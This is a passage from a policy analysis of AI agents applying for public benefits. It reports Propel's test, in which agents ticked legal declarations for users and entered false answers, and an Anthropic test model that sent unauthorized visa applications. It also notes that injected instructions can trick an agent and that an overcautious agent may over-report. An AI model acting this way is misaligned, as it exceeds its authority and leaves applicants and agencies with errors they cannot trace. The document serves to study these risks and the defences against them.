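The false answers about the Social Security number could interfere with identity proofing. A state can't match an applicant against Social Security records if she is listed on the form as having no number, so a real person's application would start to look like one for an invented person.

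The agents had little need to guess. A SNAP application is legally valid with only a name, an address and a signature, and submitting these sets the filing date and starts the state's 30-day deadline. An agent could leave a question blank for the applicant to answer later, and she would keep the same filing date.

Claude compared a bank statement with the form and pointed out that the balances differed, which a hurried human helper might not have done.

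Propel calls the test exploratory, and it used too few cases to estimate an error rate: two agents and one very simple household. Both products have since been given newer models, which may well handle drop-down menus better. Better models won't necessarily stop ticking legal boxes, because that depends on what the company lets its product do.

### Other trials

A system built for particular forms can be far more accurate. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports an audit by the developer of a health-care phone agent that fills in forms from what callers say. Reviewers rechecked every field in a sample of 2.5% of calls in late 2025. They corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in another, and fewer than 0.6% of calls had any error. Errors are more likely on a long benefits form. At 0.17% per field, a form with 100 fields would have about a 16% chance of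 containing at least one error, assuming errors were independent.

Spoken forms could also help people who find typing difficult. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent for enrolling people in a health program in rural India. Its developers built their dataset from scripts recorded by paid Hindi speakers, not real users. They warn that a wrong entry could delay or deny someone's access to care, and want the agent to confirm answers before anyone uses it at scale.

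British government pilots have concentrated on guidance. GOV.UK Chat won't answer questions outside official guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and in the pilot it sometimes failed to answer questions because of how users phrased them. A separate assistant will start with jobs and training and remember a user's earlier visits, according to HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant* (2026). Anthropic, which supplies the model, says the assistant is meant to guide people through government processes as well as answer questions. A government that runs the agent itself at least knows which software is acting and can decide what that software may do.

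The widest test, reported in *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), had agents look for the official way to get a birth certificate in 166 countries, but stopped at the login, before any identity check. In every country, chatbots' scores for describing services were higher than agents' average score for reaching this one. The size of the gap means little, because the two scores come from different tasks and scoring criteria, and the agents graded their own attempts before another model audited the logs.

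Jordan and colleagues recommend making public information easier for agents to reach. They don't extend this recommendation to logins, payments and identity checks, where obstacles may serve a purpose.

### How many applicants use agents

In a March 2025 survey by Salesforce, which sells AI agents to governments, 87% of 1,000 Americans said they would use an agent to deal with government processes, according to Route Fifty's *Majority of applicants say they’d use AI agent to navigate public benefits*. People who said yes may still not trust an agent with their Social Security numbers. The survey also found that 31% thought the application process was confusing, which is probably a better guide to the need for help.

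Most data on actual use are about chatbots. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a Google study that found about 1% of requests to Gemini seek help with government. Jordan and colleagues report from the same research that, in the United States, the share of AI use that goes to government services and civic obligations is nearly 20 times the share of people's time spent on them, and that about half of those conversations happen outside normal working hours. In Australia, 21% of people said they had used generative AI to find information about government services. These figures don't measure how many people let an agent fill in a form.

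Schmitz and colleagues also looked for surges in demand for government services that officials or a credible outside source had blamed on AI. They found 84 in 11 countries. In 87% of them, people used AI to write text, and in almost all they handled the rest of the process themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident".

That may be partly because nobody can see them. Officials notice a court filing that runs to thousands of pages, but a form with short fields looks much the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A fair number of honest applicants could already be using agents on benefits forms without any agency knowing.

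The same collection includes a benefits fraud that did use AI. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. An identity check wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the claimants may be who they say they are.

### What the law expects of human helpers

People have long helped each other apply for benefits, and the law treats their help in different ways. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* distinguishes assisters, who explain and prepare applications without taking on liability, from preparers, who answer for what they submit, and representatives, who act in the applicant's place. Federal rules set out the details for each program:

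| Helper | Who may act | How authority is recorded | Who signs | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP authorised representative | An adult who knows the household's circumstances | In writing, by a responsible member of the household | A household member or the representative, under penalty of perjury | The household repays; a representative who caused the overpayment can owe it too |
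| Medicaid authorised representative | A person or an organisation | In a signed designation, which the applicant can end | The applicant or the representative, under penalty of perjury | The representative takes on the applicant's duties within the scope of the designation |
| FAFSA helper | Anyone who charges no fee | By signature and identifying number on the paper form; nowhere online | The student, and on paper the helper as well | The student repays aid she wasn't due; anyone who knowingly lies can face prosecution |
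| Paid tax preparer | Someone registered with the tax authority | By signature and registration number on the return | The taxpayer, under penalty of perjury, and the preparer | The taxpayer owes the tax; the preparer can face penalties |
| Holder of a tax power of attorney | Mainly lawyers, accountants and other qualified individuals | On a form the taxpayer signs | Usually still the taxpayer | The taxpayer owes the tax |

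In SNAP, a household has to repay benefits it received because its representative gave wrong information. Propel therefore overstates how well SNAP applicants are protected when it writes that representatives absorb the legal risk of acting for someone.

An AI agent can't hold most of these roles because it isn't an adult, it can't qualify as a tax professional, and nobody can fine it. Medicaid comes closest to allowing one, because it lets an organisation be a representative. A company that runs an agent could perhaps accept the appointment, but it would also have to take on a representative's duties.

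In 2015, Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, added a feature that used people's tax information to prepare SNAP applications. According to Propel, the company listed itself as the authorised representative and faxed the forms to states without first arranging this with them. Some forms contained only special characters, and the federal agency in charge of SNAP had to issue emergency guidance. Intuit soon shut the feature down, leaving families unsure where their applications stood.

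Propel therefore proposes treating agents as assisters. Its draft principles would have agents identify themselves, act on legal declarations only if the user sees the full text, and let her review anything that affects her eligibility. She could also withdraw an agent's access at any time without losing her own. Both agents in the April test broke the principle on legal declarations.

The assister role fits what an agent does, but it leaves the applicant responsible for nearly all the agent's mistakes. Human assisters aren't liable either, but somebody usually trains and supervises them. Volunteers in the federal tax help program, for example, must pass a test before they prepare returns, while no agency tests a consumer agent before it fills in a SNAP form.

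Rules for human helpers don't prevent abuse by themselves, as GAO's findings on health insurance brokers showed.

#### Sharing a login

Unlike a SNAP representative, who acts under his own name, an agent that uses an applicant's password acts under hers, so the agency's records show every entry it makes as her own work. She can end the agent's access by changing the password, but she can't limit what it does before then.

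If a student gives an agent her StudentAid.gov password, despite the rule against sharing it, the agent can also sign the FAFSA for her.

The student could log in herself and then let the agent take over the browser. ChatGPT offered something similar in Propel's test when it paused to ask whether its user wanted to sign in. This keeps the password secret, but the agent can still submit the form. To let the agent fill in the form but not sign it, the program would have to ask at the end for something the agent doesn't have, or give the agent its own, more limited access, as a delegation credential would.

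### One wrong income figure

Suppose a mother of two earns $900 every two weeks and asks an agent to apply for SNAP. The agent reads her pay stub and enters $900 as her monthly income. States usually multiply biweekly pay by 2.15 to get monthly income, so the agent should have entered $1,935.

SNAP disregards 20% of earnings and then reduces the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of countable income. Leaving aside any deduction for rent, the missing $1,035 would raise her benefit by about $248 a month. Over six months, the state would overpay her by nearly $1,500.

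She has to repay that money even if the mistake was honest. SNAP households also have to repay when the agency made the error. She faces a further penalty only if she broke the rules deliberately. If the state shows this by clear and convincing evidence, it bars her from SNAP for a year for a first violation, and prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases.

The form alone can't settle this, because the same $900 could have got there in several ways:

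| What happened | What a good record would show | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the pay stub | The correct pay stub, and an entry the agent took from it | Correct the figure, recover the money and look for the same error in other applications |
| The applicant gave the wrong figure by mistake | The figure she typed, with no sign that she knew it was wrong | Correct the figure and recover the money |
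| The agent guessed, or submitted the form against instructions | No source for the figure, or an instruction to wait for her approval | Correct or withdraw the application and raise it with the company |
| The applicant lied | An instruction to enter less than she knew she earned | Investigate her for fraud |
| A thief applied in her name | A login, device or bank account that isn't hers | Stop payment and help the real person |

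A useful record would be fairly short, with the applicant's instructions, the source of each figure that affects the benefit, any changes, and what she saw and approved before submission. It should also show whether she or the agent ticked the declaration.

If the agent ticked the box, the state has weaker evidence that the applicant read the warning about false statements. An honest applicant might then be unable to prove that the agent made the mistake. Applicants could also blame the agent for false statements they had told it to make.

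A fraud ring that runs its own agent can invent this kind of record, so the agency would need some evidence of who made it and whether anyone had changed it. A full transcript could also expose private matters unrelated to the disputed figure, such as a relative's immigration status, but an agency could ask for only the part about income. Comparing the form with an employer's wage records would often catch the wrong figure before the first payment, whoever was at fault.

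An agent can also act without an applicant. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that an Anthropic test model sent 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. A White House task force called the incidents Anthropic had disclosed "unauthorized and fraudulent".

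"Unauthorized" seems the right word for the visa forms, because fraud normally requires someone who means to deceive, and the published account doesn't identify such a person. The department still received 20 applications it should never have received, and it learned their source only when the company told it in October. A program that can't trace an agent to a principal may spend months looking for a culprit when no one intended fraud.

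### Whether to let agents in

The case for admitting agents is strongest for people who are poorly served by the current forms. A blind applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with a website could tell an agent her answers, and an agent could keep track of deadlines for someone with memory problems. *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* (Guarino) reports that when one user of an AI helper switched to Haitian Creole, the model continued in that language. The trial was small enough for staff to step in when necessary, so it doesn't show that such help would be safe across a whole state.

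Paperwork is a burden even for people who have no disability and speak good English. According to Propel, 17 million people lost Medicaid for procedural reasons after the pandemic. Some were no longer eligible, but others presumably lost coverage because they missed a letter or couldn't find a document.

States have a financial reason to be wary of agents. The SNAP payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Under a new law, most states with rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs themselves. A state might refuse agents because it can't predict how they would affect its rate. But the present rate also shows that people and agencies already make many mistakes, so agents should be compared with them.

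An agent's mistakes are more likely to repeat. If 10,000 applicants use the same product and it misreads 1% of pay stubs as the first agent did, the state overpays 100 households by about $149,000 in six months. A hundred forms with the same odd error could also look like the work of a fraud ring. If a label on each application names the product, the state can find the faulty ones and correct them together.

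Propel says that California's BenefitsCal can already record an application as AI-assisted, while other systems would need a workaround such as an uploaded cover page. Honest applicants won't want that label if it brings extra identity checks. Fraudsters can leave it off, so the extra checks would mostly burden people who told the truth.

An overcautious agent causes a different problem by reporting too much. SNAP households have to report only certain changes between reviews, and Propel's *Using AI tools to help SNAP recipients navigate simplified reporting* explains that reporting other changes makes unnecessary work for staff. An agent that reported every small change in pay could overload an office even if every report were true.

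Schmitz and colleagues expect agencies facing a surge to introduce fees, in-person visits or limits on online access, because these are quick to set up. Such measures also deter poorer and less confident applicants. Schmitz and colleagues suggest using digital identity to limit how many claims one person can make, which wouldn't affect an honest person who applies once. A rise in applications isn't necessarily a fault, since it may come from eligible people who hadn't applied before, and some governments budget on the assumption that many of them won't.

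Stolen credentials and unclear consent are better reasons for caution than the number of applications. An agent that holds thousands of people's passwords is an attractive target, and a thief who broke into it could also sign for those people wherever a password counts as a signature. A state could refuse shared passwords and declarations ticked by software but still accept forms that an agent has prepared. This would treat the agent much like a volunteer who fills in the form and hands it back. It would also fit a March 2026 White House policy framework that, according to Propel, tells states not to unduly burden the use of AI for things people may lawfully do without it.

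Handing the form back to the applicant works only if she can check it. If she can't read the summary, she could have it read aloud in her own language. If she still can't understand what she is approving, she needs a human representative who can sign for her and take responsibility for what the agent wrote.

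## Proposals to identify an agent and the person it acts for

Suppose Maria receives SNAP benefits and wants an AI agent to handle her renewal. Today she would probably have to give it her password, and the state would see only her login. Engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to give the state more information. Signed requests would show which company's agent is using the website, a delegation credential would show what Maria has allowed the agent to do, and an agent identifier would link the agent to its past behaviour.

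### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Maria's renewal would go like this:

1. The company that runs her agent, known as the operator, creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
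2. Maria asks the agent to renew her benefits. The agent uses the secret key to sign its request to the state's website, and includes the operator's web address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the published key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature against it.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can allow, limit or block the request according to its policy for that operator.

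The signature proves to the state that someone with the operator's secret key signed the request. This is better evidence than a program's stated name, which anyone can copy. The signature doesn't show that the operator is honest, that Maria is a real person or that she asked for anything. Meunier and Major deliberately leave the user's identity and permission out of the protocol.

The signature doesn't necessarily cover what the agent wrote on the form, either. It can be tied to the website alone, so anyone who obtained it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can also sign a digest, a short code calculated from the form's contents that no longer matches if the contents change. This is optional, because most automated traffic only reads pages. A state that wanted proof of the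 income figure an agent had sent would have to require a signed digest.

Maria doesn't have to do anything for this to work. The operator has to sign, and the state or a security company that protects its website has to check the signature. Meunier (2025), who works at Cloudflare, announced the first drafts in May 2025. The IETF group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the blog explainer *web-bot-auth*, but in September the protocol was still a working draft.

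Some companies are acting before the standard is finished, including Cloudflare, which already recognises signed agents. Xu and Li, who describe Cloudflare's approach, point out that an operator could also sign requests from an ordinary script, so a signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved. This matters little to a benefits agency, which has no reason to prefer one kind of software to another.

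### Delegation credentials

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for Maria to give an agent some of her powers without giving it her password. They build on OAuth, an existing standard that can, for example, let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without access to the rest of her airline account. For Maria, the steps would be:

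1. She logs in to an identity provider that the state trusts, which could be the state's own login service.
2. She registers her agent with the provider.
3. She signs a delegation token, which identifies her and the agent and lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the token to the state when it starts the renewal.
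5. The state confirms that the token is genuine and current, and refuses anything the token doesn't allow.

Maria might give the agent permission for the next two weeks to read her case file and fill in the renewal form, but not to submit the form or change her mailing address. The agent would stop after filling in the form, and the state would ask Maria to check and sign the form herself.

Writing these limits is difficult. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe them in ordinary language, have a language model turn the description into precise rules, and then approve the result. They warn that the model may misunderstand the user, who may then miss the mistake. A benefits agency could avoid most of these errors by offering a short menu of powers, since an agent can do only a limited number of things with a SNAP case.

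The token proves to the state that whoever controls Maria's account authorised this agent to take this action. This works only if the identity provider, the agent's operator and the state all support the same kind of token, and Maria sets it up.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard that South and colleagues extend, has proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens. With these, the state could record that an agent acted for Maria, instead of recording the agent as Maria. Otsuka and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because the foundation's method of asking people for consent can't keep up with agents that act constantly. That criticism is fair for a company with thousands of agents, but Maria renews her benefits rarely enough to approve each renewal.

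The problem is harder if her agent passes work to another agent, such as one that reads pay stubs. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well for a single handover but has no standard way to check a longer chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, describes credentials whose permissions an agent can reduce but not expand when it passes them on. Her agent could then give the pay-stub reader permission to read only one document.

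These proposals are mostly designs and prototypes. No government runs a system for authorising agents at scale, according to SpruceID's *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident*. SpruceID sells digital identity systems to governments, so it has an interest in their adopting such a system, but it has little reason to understate its customers' progress.

### Agent identifiers and registries

The idea of giving each agent its own identifier goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). It proposes identifying each instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system, because two sessions with the same product can behave differently. One may have received harmful instructions, for example, or an attacker may have taken it over.

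When Maria starts a session, the company running the agent would create an identifier for that session. The agent would send the identifier to the state with the renewal. The state could use it to look up the company, a description of the system, any known incidents, and any other agents that this one started or that started it. If the agent kept sending the same broken form, the state could report the identifier, and the company could stop that session without cutting off its other customers.

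The links between agents could also help investigators. Chan and colleagues describe a scammer whose agent starts many others, each of which makes fraudulent phone calls. The police could follow the links to trace any call to the original agent and its user. Investigators could do the same with a fraud ring that used one agent to start 200 others, each applying for benefits under a different name. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could often trace the scammer through network addresses, so identifiers might mainly save time. A scammer could also avoid identifiers by running his own agents or choosing a company that doesn't issue them.

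What the identifier proves depends on who issued it. A digital signature can show that the company wrote the information and that nobody has changed it since, but the information may still be wrong or out of date. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published description of the model.

They recommended limited trials, mainly for agents that make large payments or contact people, and thought that services should still admit agents without identifiers. Later authors have extended the idea in several directions:

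- South and colleagues made an agent identifier one of the parts of their delegation system.
- *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an attacker could steal an identifier, or use it to pick out a particular agent and try to trick it into transferring money.
- IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft to Web Bot Auth, proposes a standard card on which an operator lists its agent's identity, purpose, expected traffic and keys.
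- *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) introduces a public register of agent failures, which could supply the kind of history that Chan and colleagues had in mind.
- Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue for tying every AI action to a responsible human. They would have agents act through a new kind of company with identifiable human owners and a secure digital certificate, and they expect that the law would have to require this because too few people would volunteer.

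There still doesn't seem to be a general register where a state could look up Maria's agent. Cloudflare's directory of verified bots is perhaps the closest, but it lists operators' bots and agents rather than individual sessions.

### Official standards and payment schemes

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, published a concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NCCoE asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how an organisation should issue and revoke the agent's keys. It also sought views on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means making it hard for someone to deny an action later (NIST, 2026). That would matter in a dispute over whether a person or their agent had entered a wrong figure.

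Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology. The demonstration would cover agents inside enterprises and lead to a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The guide may be less useful to a SNAP office than to a bank, because an employer knows its staff and can choose the agents they use, while a SNAP office must handle whatever software the public uses.

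NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. In September it finished general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). These are relevant to agents because a thief who steals a delegation token may be able to use it until it expires. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts on agent identity, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and colleagues (2026).

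Payment companies face a similar problem when an agent shops for a customer. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists three of their schemes. Visa's identifies agents to merchants, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. Google's has the customer sign an authorisation tied to the details of the purchase, so the agent can't use it to buy something else.

A benefits agency could borrow Google's approach. Maria would approve the finished renewal form, including her income, and her approval would become invalid if the agent later changed the income figure.

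### A thief with a well-behaved agent

Now suppose Maria has never used the state's website. A thief who has her personal details and a good forgery of her driver's licence opens an account in her name and passes identity proofing. He then authorises a reputable agent to renew her benefits and have a new benefit card sent to his address. The agent follows his instructions exactly, and its operator signs every request.

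| What the state checks | Maria's agent | The thief's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's signature is valid | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's identifier is genuine and shows no incidents | Yes | Yes |
| The account holder authorised this agent | Yes | Yes |
| The action is within the agent's powers | Yes | Yes |
| The permission is current | Yes | Yes |
| The account holder passed identity proofing as Maria | Yes | Yes |

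Every check works as designed and passes. The state mistakenly accepted the thief as Maria, and the delegation credential relies on that identification.

More elaborate cryptography doesn't solve this. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents manage their own identifiers and prove their current condition each time they deal with another agent. Its security analysis assumes that whoever sets up the identity and issues the credentials has done so correctly, but that is the step the thief exploits.

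Requiring a delegation credential also excludes honest people whom the proofing system wrongly rejected. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the invented agency accepted 50 of 1,000 fraudulent applicants and rejected 450 of 9,000 honest ones. If it admitted agents only for people who had passed proofing, the 450 honest people couldn't use agents, while the 50 fraudulent applicants could. Some of those 450 would have failed because of a disability or an unusual document, so they may be the people who most need an agent's help.

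If the state doesn't verify account holders' identities, the credential proves even less. South and colleagues allow for delegation based only on an email account. The state would then know only that whoever opened the account had authorised the agent, which is no better than what it learns from a password.

The real Maria also cannot revoke the permission the thief granted, because he controls the account. She would first have to convince the state of her identity, as victims of student aid fraud have had to do. The state therefore needs a way to freeze the account and cancel every permission granted from it.

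The state could also make the theft harder by treating some powers differently from others. Filling in a renewal form is fairly harmless, but the thief profits by changing where the benefits go. Before sending a new card, the state could ask for fresh proof of identity and write to the address it already had. This would delay honest people who had just moved or lost their homes, so the state would still need staff to sort out those cases.

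### Where these proposals would help

The proposals work better against a dishonest or careless intermediary than against an impostor. Several of the cases described earlier illustrate the difference:

| Case | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's test model sent visa applications to the State Department | If the company signed its test traffic, the department could have identified the source at once |
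| Insurance brokers changed applications without the customers' permission | If brokers also needed delegation credentials, the Marketplace could have rejected those changes |
| Resellers booked British driving tests under other people's licence numbers | A delegation credential would protect learners who didn't know, but not stop those who had agreed |
| Rings claimed unemployment benefits under stolen identities | Little, if the ring could pass identity proofing |
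| Straw students lent their identities to a fraud ring | None, because the students would authorise the agents themselves |

The most immediate benefit for an honest applicant is that she no longer has to share her password. For instance, a student could let an agent fill in her FAFSA but sign it herself.

Limiting an agent's powers also reduces the damage if something goes wrong. A malicious web page or document can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into doing something its user never asked for. If Maria's agent has no permission to change her address, the state will refuse a request to change it, even if the agent was tricked into making one.

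This protection works only if the state's own system enforces the limits. If a website has a single kind of login that allows everything or nothing, the state would have to rebuild the site before it could let an agent fill in a form but not submit it. This rebuilding is probably a bigger obstacle than the cryptography, and no operator can do it for the state.

Revocation has a similar weakness. Maria can cancel her agent's permission without changing her password, but if the state checks the token only when the session begins, the agent could still finish its task. A second check just before submission would close most of that gap. Web Bot Auth has no revocation system of its own. An operator whose key is stolen can remove the key from its list, but websites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire.

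These tools would settle only part of a dispute over a wrong income figure. The delegation token shows what Maria allowed the agent to do, and a signed digest shows what the agent sent. Neither shows whether the agent misread her pay stub or she gave it the wrong number.

Signed requests also let a state trace repeated errors or abuse to one operator's software. Blocking individual sessions or accounts is usually a better first step than blocking the operator altogether. If 10,000 people use the product, blocking it to stop one fraud ring would also shut out everyone else.

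### Fraudsters who don't sign

None of this forces a fraudster to identify his agent. He can leave off the signature and have the agent pose as a person, or he can pay people to type instead. Meunier and Major accept this, and write that their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their software. They caution that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, since most requests don't have one.

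But signatures could make other evidence more useful. Take the earlier case in which the invented agency has a perfect agent detector, and 1,800 of its 9,000 honest applicants and 900 of its 1,000 frauds use agents. It now flags only the agents that haven't signed:

| Honest agents that sign | Fraudulent agents that sign | Applications flagged | Share of flagged applications that are fraudulent |
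|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,700 | 33% |
| 90% | None | 1,080 | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 630 | 71% |

If most honest agents sign, an agent that hides what it is looks much more suspicious. This is the best reply to the objection, but it depends on a detector that can recognise disguised agents without mistaking disabled people for them.

The third row shows why the agency couldn't automatically trust signed agents. Of the 2,070 signed applications it would receive, 450 (22%) would be fraudulent, more than twice the rate among all its applicants. If the agency checked signed applications less carefully, a thief with Maria's identity would have a strong reason to use a reputable agent.

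### People who run their own software

Some people run an agent on their own computer, perhaps because they don't want to send their tax records to a company. If a state admitted only agents from operators it recognised, these people would have to switch to a company's product or do without an agent. Chan and colleagues noted this risk in their original proposal and suggested an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to get the certificates they need for secure connections.

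Web Bot Auth doesn't require an operator to register with anyone. In principle, Maria's technically minded cousin could publish a key on his own website and sign his agent's requests. But the key would identify him wherever the agent went, which is why Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals. The state would also know nothing about his website, so it might treat his agent much like an unsigned one.

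Delegation offers a better answer, because the state can check who authorised the agent without knowing who made it. South and colleagues expect their system to work with agents that people run themselves. The state could accept any agent with valid permission to fill in a form, and ask the applicant to sign the result. It might have good reason to want a known operator for an agent that handles thousands of applicants' cases, but it doesn't need one when a person uses her own software for her own renewal.

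### Tracking

An identity provider that handles Maria's logins could see each time her agent used a service. Over several years, that history could show when she lost a job, applied for Medicaid or renewed a professional licence. South and colleagues suggest giving her a different pseudonym for each service, so that the services can't easily match their records. Alternatively, Maria could keep a credential herself and present it without involving the provider each time.

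SpruceID warns against a simpler design in which an agent sends its user's full identity with every request. It recommends selective disclosure, which lets the agent prove one fact, such as that a resident whose identity has been verified has authorised it, and keep the rest private.

The state has to know who Maria is to renew her SNAP benefits, and it already has her name, address and income. Selective disclosure would therefore mainly keep this information from the identity provider, the agent's operator and other agencies that don't need it.

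More privacy can also make fraud harder to find. If every session has a fresh pseudonym, the state can't easily see that one customer's agents have applied under 200 names. The operator could often see this in its own records, and the state could require it to report such patterns or to answer a court order. The state would then learn less about honest users than it would from a permanent identifier, but it would have to rely on the operator to look for fraud.

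### Gatekeeping by large firms

Cloudflare and Google employees wrote the Web Bot Auth draft. According to the blog explainer on the protocol, people from Cloudflare and Amazon co-wrote the companion draft on agent cards. These companies have the right expertise, but some of them also protect websites from bots, run agents or provide logins. A company that did all three could decide which of its competitors' agents got through. Otsuka and colleagues list a two-tier web among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach.

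The protocol is fairly open. Any operator can publish a key and any website can check it, without paying Cloudflare or asking its permission. The greater risk is in how websites use it. If a state lets its security contractor decide which agents to admit, it may admit only those on the contractor's list, and a small charity with a good benefits agent could be shut out without knowing why.

A public agency can prevent some of this by publishing its own rules for admitting agents and letting operators appeal. It can also accept logins from a public service such as Login.gov, so that nobody needs an account with a large technology company to authorise an agent. It can keep the ordinary form, the telephone line and the office open to people whose agents it refuses, since an operator's dispute with the state does not affect whether Maria is owed her benefits.

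## Proposals to prove that a real person stands behind an account

A delegation credential can tie an agent to an account, but an agency still can't tell how many accounts the owner has. Some researchers want to limit that number with personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real person. Each person can get only a limited number of these credentials and can use them without revealing their identity.

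### One credential per person from each issuer

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential and periodically has them confirm that they still hold it. Second, the person appears under a different pseudonym at each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

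A website could allow one account per credential. If the holder tried to open a second, the site would recognise her pseudonym and refuse, without needing her name. If it banned her, she couldn't open a new account.

The argument depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. The cryptography is secure only until somebody breaks the issuer's method. AI's inability to pass as a person offline helps only if enrolment includes an office visit or relies on something the person had to obtain in person, such as a passport. If the issuer accepts a photograph of the passport, the credential is only as reliable as the software that checks the photograph. Some products in the Homeland Security tests accepted more than 10% of fake documents.

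Adler and colleagues also want people to have a choice of issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over its users. But each additional issuer gives everyone, including fraudsters, another credential.

### How a blind signature works

An issuer could simply sign a numbered token for each person, but it would then recognise the number if a website reported it. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised for electronic payments in the 1980s, lets the issuer sign a token without seeing it. Here is a version with numbers small enough to check by hand:

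1. The issuer publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret.
2. The user's browser picks a random token, 17, and a random mask, 2. It multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 4.
3. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token. It raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16.
4. The browser divides 16 by its mask and gets 8, which is the issuer's signature on 17.
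5. The browser gives a website the token and the signature. The website cubes 8 to get 512, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 17. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw 4 and 16, while the website saw 17 and 8. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the two pairs, because a different token could have produced the same 4, such as a token of 5 with a mask of 20. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret number.

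The issuer can still count how many tokens it signs for each person, and the website can refuse a token it has already seen. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) explains that a token can also be limited to one website on one day without the issuer learning which.

The cryptography alone doesn't prevent every way of linking a token to a person. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, points out that if a browser fetches a token and uses it a minute later, the issuer and the website could link the two events by their timing. Browsers should therefore collect tokens in advance. An issuer could also track people by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so browsers should accept only a key that the issuer has published for everyone.

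### What to accept as proof of a person

A blind signature hides who someone is but can't establish that she is a person. The issuer has to settle that at enrolment, and the main proposals do so in very different ways:

| | World | PACT | Clear Human Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | A private operator's device scans her iris | A company confirms that she has an account, subscription or phone number | An issuer checks the identity data in her state wallet |
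| What a site learns | That she is a unique human, with a code that exposes repeat use in the same context | Whether she is within the site's rate limit | That she has a valid token, and which issuer signed it |
| Who can't take part | People who can't reach a scanner or don't want a scan | People with no account or number that the site's chosen checker accepts | People without a wallet or a device to run it |
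| Status | In use | Early draft specifications | A proposal that depends on wallets most EU states haven't launched |

World, formerly Worldcoin, has verified about 18 million people by its own count, according to Porcelli. It scans people's irises, which are difficult to enrol twice, so it has a strong basis for limiting each person to one credential. But people have to trust one private operator with a scan of a body part they can't replace. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions.

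PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) relies on things people already have, such as a subscription. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells VPNs, which hide a user's network address. The company would give each subscriber's browser some anonymous endorsements. When a subscriber visited a website, her browser would exchange one for a credential with a hidden balance. The site could raise the balance for good behavior and lower it for bad, but it would never see the balance or learn which company had endorsed her.

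Because of that secrecy, the site can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, so Mozilla says the site has to start everyone at the level that suits the weakest kind it accepts. Mozilla counts phone numbers as naturally scarce, but vendors sell phone verification on most platforms for well under a dollar. If a site accepted phone numbers, a fraudster could get in for that price. PACT may still slow down someone who wants to send millions of requests, which is its main purpose, but it isn't designed to establish that each account belongs to a different person.

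Cloudflare and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge are developing PACT together and plan to submit it for standardisation (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Engineers published the first draft specifications in July 2026.

The Clear Human Web relies on the state to decide who is a person. Each EU country must supply its residents' wallets with identity data unique to the holder. The user would show this data to one issuer, which would blind-sign a limited number of tokens. Her browser would then spend one token at each site she visited. Websites would never deal with the wallet, so Porcelli argues they wouldn't have to register with the authorities to use the system.

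### Europe's late wallets

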